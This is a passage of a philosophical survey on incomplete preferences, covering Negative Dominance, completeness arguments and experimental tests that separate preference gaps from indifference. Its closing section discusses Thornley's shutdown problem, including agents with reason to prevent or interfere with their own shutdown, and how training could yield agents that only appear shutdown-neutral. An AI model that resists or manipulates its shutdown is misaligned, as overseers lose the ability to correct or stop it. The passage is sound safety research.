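Defenders of independence must also explain how one gamble can be better than another when none of its outcomes is better than any of the other's. Francis and Gustafsson offer an explanation. Suppose an employer offers you either a salary of $160,000 with 35 days of vacation or a mystery package, which is equally likely to be $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The mystery package averages $150,000 and 30 days. If you value both money and vacation linearly, you would presumably prefer the known package, because it is better on average in both respects. You might do so even if you didn't prefer it to getting either of the possible mystery packages for certain. Your preference would then violate Negative Dominance, but it would rest entirely on your concern for money and vacation.

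Francis and Gustafsson say that Negative Dominance is fetishistic because it makes people care whether an outcome is preferred overall, beyond caring about what makes it preferable. Lederman makes the same charge against independence, saying that it makes people care about features of a gamble as a whole that none of its outcomes has.

The disagreement comes from the order in which we combine pay and meaning with the two sides of the coin. Compared with M, L has 2.5 points more pay and 1.5 less meaning, and T has 1.5 less pay and 2.5 more meaning. If we first average pay and meaning separately across the two sides of the coin, the lottery is ahead of M by half a point on each. If we first combine pay and meaning on each side, we have to weigh a gain in one against a loss in the other, which the agent can't do, so the calculation stops there. For an agent with a single weight for pay against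 meaning, the order makes no difference.

Lederman objects that averaging by respect discards the fact that high pay comes only with low meaning. This would matter to someone who values extra pay less in a job without meaning. But the job agent values pay the same way whatever the meaning, so losing that information makes no difference to it. For agents like this, Francis and Gustafsson's explanation seems sufficient, and Negative Dominance is the principle to reject. It is less clear what to say about people for whom the value of one good depends more on the others.

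Lederman suggests a different explanation for those who, like Broome, think that one option is always at least as good as the other and that in hard cases it is vague which is better. On this view, it is definite that L or T is better than M, but indefinite which. The lottery could then be definitely better than M even though neither job is definitely better than M. Someone who thinks the jobs are truly incomparable can't use this explanation.

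### An argument for completeness

Tarsney and colleagues use Negative Dominance to argue that no outcomes are incomparable in value. Their argument puts people where the job example has goods. Suppose a life in law and a life in teaching are incomparable, and consider two lotteries that affect two people:

| | Lottery 1, heads | Lottery 1, tails | Lottery 2, heads | Lottery 2, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
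| First person | law | teaching | law with a raise | teaching |
| Second person | teaching | law | law | teaching |

Both lotteries give each person an even chance of law or teaching, but in lottery 2 the first person's law career comes with a raise. Under a principle that Tarsney and colleagues call Personal Good, if everyone is equally likely to exist in both lotteries, and one lottery gives some people stochastically dominant prospects and everyone else equally good ones, that lottery is better. Lottery 2 is therefore better. However, both outcomes of lottery 2 are incomparable with both outcomes of lottery 1, because they differ in who has which career and any raise is too small to make one outcome better. Negative Dominance then implies that lottery 2 is not better.

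The rule that one outcome is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody fails for the same reason as the stricter principle about states. If we read the three states in the table of gambles A, B and C as three people, the rule ranks the outcomes in a cycle.

The conflict is harder to avoid than the one with independence, because Personal Good requires only that each person's prospects satisfy Stochastic Dominance. It doesn't require independence or neutrality about risk. Lederman's alternative theory doesn't avoid the conflict either, because it assumes that each good can be ranked completely on its own, and here the ranking of each person's own good is incomplete.

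Tarsney and colleagues extend the argument to trade-offs between whole populations and to views on which adding a person with a certain kind of life produces an outcome incomparable with the original. They also argue that a complete ranking of outcomes implies a complete ranking of lotteries with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities. We can replace each outcome with an equally good one containing different people, so that nobody exists in more than one state, and then move everyone into a single state. This leaves each person's prospects unchanged and turns the comparison between two lotteries into a comparison between two outcomes. The extension to lotteries needs further assumptions, including transitivity and Stochastic Dominance.

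A believer in incomparability can reply by rejecting one of the two principles. Bader, who noticed the puzzle independently, would give up Personal Good. Egalitarians also have a reason to reject it, because it ignores how equal people will end up being. Others may doubt that a lottery can be good for a person at all, since nobody benefits from how her life might have gone. Tarsney and colleagues accept that these reasons are serious but note that none has any evident connection with incomparability.

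They think the more natural reply is to reject Negative Dominance, particularly for those who understand incomparability as indeterminacy between complete rankings. This reply is a problem for anyone who accepts Statewise Maximality. If no outcome of one gamble is preferred to any outcome of another, then none is preferred to the other gamble's outcome in the same state, so reasons to doubt Negative Dominance are also reasons to doubt Statewise Maximality.

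The two principles also conflict when everything is comparable, if lotteries can have infinitely many outcomes. Tarsney and colleagues describe a lottery in which one person exists in the first state and has a bad life, worth −1. In the second state she has a good life, worth 1, and two new people have bad ones. In the third state those three have good lives and four new people have bad ones, and so on. Each state is two-thirds as likely as the one before, so each possible person has a two-thirds chance of a good life if she exists. But the total value is −1 in every state.

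Exchanging the good and bad lives gives a second lottery, in which everyone's chance of a good life falls to one-third and the total is 1 in every state. By Personal Good, the first lottery is better. But if we judge outcomes by their totals, every outcome of the second lottery is better than every outcome of the first, so Negative Dominance rules out preferring the first. At least one of the principles therefore fails in some cases even if value is complete, which makes it easier to doubt that both hold whenever outcomes are incomparable.

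Lederman is also cautious about inferring completeness from the conflict with independence. The conflict is some evidence for completeness, since it disappears if every pair of options can be ranked. But it concerns gambles, and what makes one gamble better than another may not be the same relation that makes one outcome better than another. It is easy to say which of two piles of dollar bills is worth more, and much harder to say which of two casino bets is. The difficulty with the bets is no reason to revise our view of the piles.

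Lederman adds that if outcomes can be incomparable in value, rationality is unlikely to require complete preferences over them. Suppose someone knows that neither of two lives would be better for her and that nothing else is at stake. If she has no preference between them, it is hard to see what reason she would have to form one.

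## Telling a gap from indifference by observed choice

Suppose an employer offers the job agent the law job L or the teaching job T, and the agent takes L. An observer who sees only this choice can't tell whether the agent prefers L, is indifferent, or has a preference gap. If the agent gets the same offer many times and sometimes takes T, a stable preference becomes unlikely, but indifference and a gap explain the choices equally well. An indifferent agent can take either job because both are optimal, and an agent with a gap can take either because both are maximal. Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, holds that no behaviour in a one-shot choice can distinguish the two.

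Whether there is a gap to find depends on whether preferences are revealed or psychological, a distinction of Michael Mandler's that Lederman draws on. If preferences are only a summary of choices, there is no gap to find, but the preferences may not be transitive. The job agent might choose T over L⁺, the law job with half a point more pay, then L over T, and later L⁺ over L. If preferences are psychological attitudes, the same agent has transitive preferences with a gap, and its choices are only evidence of those attitudes. The tests below use choices as evidence, and each assumes something about how an agent with a gap behaves.

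### Choices from many menus

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argued that the preferences we infer from choices need not be complete, contrary to common belief. Their method compares choices from different menus. Let C(S) be the set of options that an agent is willing to choose from a menu S, and suppose we know C(S) for every menu drawn from a finite collection of options. We call x revealed non-inferior to y if the agent is willing to choose x from some menu that also contains y.

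The standard consistency condition is the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP). It requires the agent to be willing to choose an option x from a menu if x is revealed non-inferior to *some* option the agent would choose from that menu. The job agent violates WARP in the same way it violates Sen's property beta, because it is willing to choose L from {L, T} but only L⁺ or T from {L, L⁺, T}.

Eliaz and Ok replace WARP with the weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority (WARNI), which applies to an option x only if x is revealed non-inferior to *every* option the agent would choose from the menu. The job agent satisfies this axiom. It never takes L when L⁺ is available, so L is not revealed non-inferior to L⁺, and WARNI does not apply to L on the menu of three.

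Their theorem says that an agent satisfies WARNI if and only if some preorder makes C(S) the set of maximal options on every menu S. To find the preorder, let x ≻ y when the agent would choose only x from {x, y}. The main steps of the proof are short:

1. If the agent would choose x from S, then x is revealed non-inferior to every y in S. By WARNI, the agent would also choose x from {x, y}, so y ≻ x is false. Everything the agent would choose is therefore maximal.
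2. If x is maximal in S, the agent would choose x from {x, y} for every y in C(S). So x is revealed non-inferior to all of C(S), and by WARNI the agent would choose x from S.
3. If x ≻ y and y ≻ z, neither y nor z is maximal in {x, y, z}, so the agent would choose only x. If it were also willing to choose z from {x, z}, WARNI would require it to choose z from the menu of three. So x ≻ z, and strict preference is transitive.

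This settles every strict preference, but maximal choice depends only on strict preferences, so it leaves open whether the agent is indifferent between L and T or has a preference gap. Eliaz and Ok settle this by comparing both with third options. They count an agent as indifferent between two options exactly when it prefers neither to the other and would rank both the same way against every other option. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, call a preorder regular if its indifferences match this definition, and they show that only one regular preorder fits a given agent's choices. The agent has a gap between L and T because it always takes L⁺ over L but would choose either option when offered L⁺ and T.

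### How third options can mislead

The result depends on which options we can offer. Suppose that the collection contains only L, L⁺, T and the plain (3.5, 3.5) job M. The agent has a gap between T and M, but it doesn't prefer either of them to anything in the collection, or anything in the collection to either of them. T and M therefore compare the same way with every third option, and the test counts them as indifferent. If we add a plain job that scores 3.6, the agent always takes the new job over M but may choose either the new job or T, so the test detects the gap. If preferences are transitive, one such separating option is enough to prove a gap, but a finding of indifference could change whenever we add an option.

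The test also assumes that the agent is willing to choose every maximal option and nothing else. The table below shows which jobs four agents would sometimes choose if they received each offer many times.

| Agent | {L, T} | {L⁺, T} | {L, L⁺} | {L, T, M} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has a gap, takes any maximal job | L, T | L⁺, T | L⁺ | L, T, M |
| has complete preferences, with a weight of 0.5 on pay | L, T | L⁺ | L⁺ | L, T |
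| has a gap, but always maximizes with a weight of 0.6 | L | L⁺ | L⁺ | L |
| has complete preferences, but its weight varies from 0.3 to 0.7 | L, T | L⁺, T | L⁺ | L, T |

The agent that settles on a weight of 0.6 has the same gap as the first agent, but its choices satisfy WARP, so its preferences look complete. The agent with a varying weight has complete preferences at each moment, yet on pairs of jobs it behaves exactly like the agent that takes any maximal job. Their choices differ only on the menu of three. The agent with the varying weight sometimes takes M over L and sometimes takes M over T, but never takes M when L and T are both available, which violates WARNI.

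An agent with a gap that follows Levi's E-admissibility rule would also reject M from the menu of three, and so would violate WARNI. Lombardi's *What Kind of Preference Maximization Does the Weak Axiom of Revealed Non-inferiority Characterize?* connects the axiom to the idea that the agent must prefer some chosen option to each option it rejects. E-admissibility doesn't meet this standard, because it rejects M although the agent prefers neither L nor T to M. So an agent that violates WARNI may still have a gap, and may only be choosing by a stricter rule than maximality.

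An agent that misses small differences can also appear to have a gap in its preferences. Suppose an agent cares only about pay but notices only differences of more than 1 point. It reliably takes a job that pays 6.2 over one that pays 5, but it may choose either job when one pays 5.6 and the other pays 5 or 6.2. The test indicates a gap between 5 and 5.6, although the agent has no conflict of values. Ok and Tserenjigmid use a formal version of this pattern, the Luce threshold preorder, and find that several well-known models of random choice lead to it.

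### Sweetening, trading and waiting

A sweetening test applies the same idea to a single pair. We improve one option, or worsen it (which Elliott Thornley calls souring), by an amount that the agent reliably notices, and see whether its lack of preference persists. A single sweetening can miss a gap, as when we improve the (7, 2) job and the cautious agent then prefers it to M. Souring the (7, 2) job would reveal this gap. Too large a change can also miss a gap, for example by making L better than T at every weight.

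Mandler's test uses sequences of trades. Swapping L⁺ for T and then T for L leaves the job agent worse off. This can't happen when an agent is indifferent between the options it swaps, because it prefers exactly the same things to both. In *The Myth of the Indifference Curve*, Mandler (2025) later shows that two definitions of indifference are equivalent. Under the first, the two options have the same better options and the same worse options. Under the second, adding a trade between them never makes a harmless sequence of trades harmful. This is the same relation that Eliaz and Ok reach through choices from menus, so it is just as sensitive to which other options exist.

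An agent with a gap can avoid a losing series of trades, though, through Bewley's inertia or by sticking to one Aumann utility. Refusing to trade in either direction, even for half a point more pay, is some evidence of a gap. But people with complete preferences may also refuse, because they have become attached to what they own or find trading a nuisance.

We can also let the agent decline to choose. In a model by Georgios Gerasimou, a person chooses only if the menu has an optimal option, and otherwise defers. If the job agent behaved like this, it would take L⁺ from {L, L⁺} and defer when offered {L, T}. It would still defer if we added L⁺ to the second menu, whereas an indifferent agent would never have a reason to defer. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) tested the model in an experiment. For most of the subjects who departed from utility maximization by deferring, rather than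 by choosing inconsistently, the model explained their behaviour better than utility maximization did.

People put off choices for other reasons, such as fatigue, a complicated menu or a lack of any attractive option. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, removed the last reason by offering only lotteries over sums of money, and they attached a small expected cost to deferring. Their 308 subjects seldom deferred, and did so mainly on menus of complicated lotteries or menus where no lottery stochastically dominated the others. A gap would explain this, but so would the effort of working out complicated odds. The cost might also have persuaded some undecided subjects to pick something.

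Eric Danan tells a gap from indifference by whether the agent would give something up to keep its options open. Danan distinguishes a behavioural preference, which is what the agent would take if it had to choose, from a cognitive preference, which is what it likes and may be incomplete. An agent that is indifferent between two jobs, and expects to remain so, has no reason to give anything up to postpone the decision. An undecided agent may give something up to postpone it, in the hope of making up its mind.

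But an agent with complete preferences may also give something up to wait. Suppose it thinks that its weight on pay will turn out to be either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability. It averages the two weights and is indifferent between L and T, which are both worth 4. If it waits, it can take T if the weight is 0.3 or L if the weight is 0.7, and the job it takes is then worth 4.8. It would therefore give up almost 0.8 points to wait. Sweetening distinguishes this agent from the job agent, because this agent would prefer L⁺ to T if it had to choose now. The flexibility test can also miss a gap. An agent that expects never to be able to rank L and T has nothing to gain by waiting, and one that dislikes being undecided might give something up to have the choice made for it.

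### An experiment with gift cards

Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let people choose more than one option. The 138 subjects at the University of St Andrews saw 50 menus, each with two, three or four options from a set of six. Every option was a pair of £10 gift cards for places near the university, such as supermarkets, coffee shops and a bookshop. At the end, the computer picked one menu at random, and the subject's earlier decision on that menu determined the payoff:

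- A subject who had ticked only some of the options now chose one option from the whole menu. She received it along with her full cash payment if she had ticked it earlier, and with a smaller payment if she hadn't.
- A subject who had ticked everything received the full cash payment and a random option from the menu.

An indifferent subject loses nothing by ticking everything. A subject who prefers one option risks getting something worse if she ticks everything. Subjects ticked both options on 16% of the menus of two, and 71% of subjects ticked every option on at least one menu. On menus of two, subjects took about 5.8 seconds on average when they ticked one option and 7.6 seconds when they ticked both. Gerasimou notes that the extra time might reflect a harder decision or just an extra click.

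Gerasimou measured each subject's consistency by the smallest number of decisions that must be removed for the rest to fit a complete and transitive ranking that allows ties. The average was 10.8 out of 50. Among 10,000 simulated subjects who chose at random, the lowest count was 25. Gerasimou treats the 100 of 138 real subjects with counts of 15 or less as approximate utility maximizers. The best-fitting rankings of 83% of these subjects contained at least one indifference, and the average was more than three.

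These results show that people are often willing to take more than one option, but the analysis counts this as indifference. Suppose the job agent took part, with jobs in place of gift cards. It might tick both jobs on {L, T} and on {L⁺, T}, but only L⁺ on {L, L⁺}. No complete ranking fits all three decisions, so the method would remove one as a mistake and report an indifference that the agent doesn't have. Some of the inconsistency and indifference in the results could therefore come from gaps.

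The incentives are also weaker on larger menus. A subject who ticks two of three options can put off choosing between them without penalty. This suits someone who is undecided, but it also gives her no reason to avoid ticking an inferior option, because she can still take the better one at the end. Menus of two therefore give the cleanest evidence, since ticking both options means accepting a random draw. Even so, the job agent has no preference between taking L and an even chance of L or T, so it too could tick both.

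*Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021) addresses this problem more directly. Its 282 subjects could also choose several gift-card bundles, and they had to choose in one treatment but not in another. The analysis compares how well the choices fit utility maximization and other models, including undominated choice, which permits any maximal option.

### Coin flips and repeated choices

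Offering a coin toss is another way to let people express a lack of preference. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. One group of 62 people could choose a patient or flip a coin, while another group of 60 had to choose a patient. Both groups answered the same 15 questions. For each question, the researchers called the patient with more votes the majority patient.

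| | Majority patient | Minority patient | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | not available |

If people flipped the coin only when they thought the patients equally deserving, those flips should split evenly when people have to choose, giving the majority patient about 77% of the forced votes. The actual share was 83%, and McElfresh and colleagues reject the hypothesis that each flip was equivalent to half a vote for each patient. Many people who would have flipped the coin probably leaned towards the majority patient. They may have wanted to avoid responsibility for the decision, or had reasons on both sides that they couldn't weigh precisely. A coin flip is therefore weak evidence of either indifference or a gap, especially in moral choices.

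If an agent chooses repeatedly, no special option is needed. Ok and Tserenjigmid apply Eliaz and Ok's method to how often an agent chooses each option, and count the agent as willing to choose any option it ever chooses. In one of their examples, an agent chooses x half the time against y and half the time against z, but always chooses y over z. If its preferences were complete, it would be indifferent between x and each of the others, and so between y and z. The job agent's choices have this pattern when x is T, y is L⁺ and z is L. Ok and Tserenjigmid conclude that this agent is more plausibly undecided about x than indifferent.

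Ok and Tserenjigmid's test uses only whether a frequency is zero, so it is sensitive to mistakes. Someone who chooses x over y 99% of the time counts as lacking a strict preference, although they think it more plausible that she prefers x and occasionally slips. If she chooses each option in every menu at least some of the time, the test is consistent with her being indifferent between all of them. An agent might also choose inferior options to experiment. They therefore treat passing the test as necessary, but not sufficient, for concluding that choices vary because of indifference or indecision.

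People also learn during an experiment. Dohmen and Gerasimou gave their subjects the same 15 menus five times without feedback. In the last round, 57.5% of subjects made choices that fitted utility maximization with strict preferences, nearly twice as many as in the first. If we read every change of mind as a lack of preference, we would mistake some of this learning for indifference or gaps. But learning doesn't explain every change, since about a quarter of subjects were consistent with utility maximization throughout, and about half of those revealed at least one indifference between different lotteries.

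### Agents that accept shutdown

Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, proposes using preference gaps to keep AI agents under control. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when people press a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley considers the agent's preferences over trajectories, the possible courses of its life. The length of a trajectory is the time until shutdown.

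Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would reliably choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each. It is indifferent if every sweetening (improvement) or souring (worsening) of either option would produce the corresponding preference. It has a gap if its lack of preference would survive at least one such change. This is in effect Eliaz and Ok's third-option test, since a third option that separates X from Y is a sweetening or souring of one of them that still leaves the agent without a preference between it and the other.

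Thornley links these definitions to the usual ones, which use weak preference. If weak preference is transitive, a gap in Thornley's sense is always a gap in the usual sense. The converse requires that whenever two options are in a gap, some sweetening or souring shows it. T and M fail this condition when the only other options are L and L⁺, because neither L nor L⁺ is a sweetening or souring of T or M.

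A simple theorem shows why Thornley wants gaps. Suppose an agent prefers a long trajectory in which it earns $2 to a long one in which it earns $1, and lacks a preference between the $1 trajectory and a short one. If its preferences are complete, it must be indifferent between the $1 trajectory and the short one, so it prefers the $2 trajectory to the short one and may have a reason to prevent its own shutdown. However many long trajectories there are, an agent with complete preferences can lack a preference between the short trajectory and at most one of them, while an agent with gaps can lack a preference between the short trajectory and all of them.

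Thornley proposes training agents to have preferential gaps between trajectories of different lengths by giving them lower reward when they repeatedly choose trajectories of the same length. The agents would then learn to vary the length, which would indicate a lack of preference. We could tell a gap from indifference by raising the earnings on the long trajectory and seeing whether the agent still sometimes chooses the short one.

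Sami Petersen has pointed out, however, that different preferences can produce the same choices. An agent trained in this way might have complete preferences over whole series of choices and like variety because variety earned it reward. Conversely, an agent with a gap might always choose the long trajectory, as the job agent always chooses law when it settles on a weight of 0.6. Thornley's definition avoids part of this problem because it counts reliably choosing the long trajectory as preferring it, and for safety the agent's choices matter more than any hidden attitude. But the definition concerns what the agent *would* choose, and we observe only some of its choices. An agent that likes variety might behave differently if it could make only one choice and the stakes were high.

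The theory of multi-utility representations shows what gaps between lengths would imply for lotteries. Suppose a set U of utility functions represents the agent's preferences, and that the functions may shift freely between lengths. This means that if u is in U, so is any function we get by adding a constant c₁ to the utility of every trajectory of length 1, a constant c₂ to every trajectory of length 2, and so on. Let pₙ and qₙ be the probabilities that lotteries p and q give to length n. With the shifted function, the difference between their expected utilities is

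E_p(u) − E_q(u) + Σ cₙ(pₙ − qₙ).

If pₙ and qₙ differ for some n, a large enough positive or negative cₙ can give either lottery the higher expected utility. Some functions in the set therefore rank p above q and others rank q above p, so the two lotteries are in a gap. If the lotteries give every length the same probability, the constants cancel, and the agent prefers p or q whenever the remaining terms rank them the same way under every function.

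This agent has no preference for preventing its own shutdown or against paying to prevent it. Suppose that if it leaves the button alone, it has an even chance of shutting down early with $1 or late with $2. If it interferes, the chance of an early shutdown falls to 0.4, but it loses $0.20 either way. Let its utility be the money it earns plus a constant c for a late shutdown. Leaving the button alone is then worth 1.5 + 0.5c, and interfering is worth 1.4 + 0.6c. Interfering is better only when c is above 1, so both actions are maximal, although interfering leaves the agent with less money whether it shuts down early or late.

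To exclude such choices, Thornley adds a principle called Timestep Dominance. Roughly, an agent must choose one lottery over another if it does at least as well given each possible length and better given some length, whatever the probabilities of the lengths. But this principle conflicts with representing the agent by a set of utility functions that must all agree, if every short trajectory is in a gap with every long one. Consider two lotteries:

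- A gives a short trajectory with $2 with probability 1 − ε, and a long one with $2 otherwise.
- B gives a long trajectory with $1 with probability 1 − ε, and a short one with $1 otherwise.

A does better at each length, so by Timestep Dominance every function in the set must rate A at least as high as B. Letting ε shrink towards 0 shows that every function rates the short trajectory with $2 at least as high as the long one with $1, so the agent weakly prefers the short one and there is no gap. With finitely many trajectories, any preorder that satisfies independence and mixture continuity has a representation by such a set. So an agent that has all of Thornley's gaps and satisfies Timestep Dominance must violate transitivity, independence or mixture continuity.

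Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that technical solutions impose a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. The agent with freely shifting utilities would lose a great deal, because almost any action slightly changes the probability of an early shutdown, so the agent would have no preference between most of its options. Timestep Dominance restores a preference when one option does at least as well at every length and better at some, but not when an option does better at one length and worse at another.
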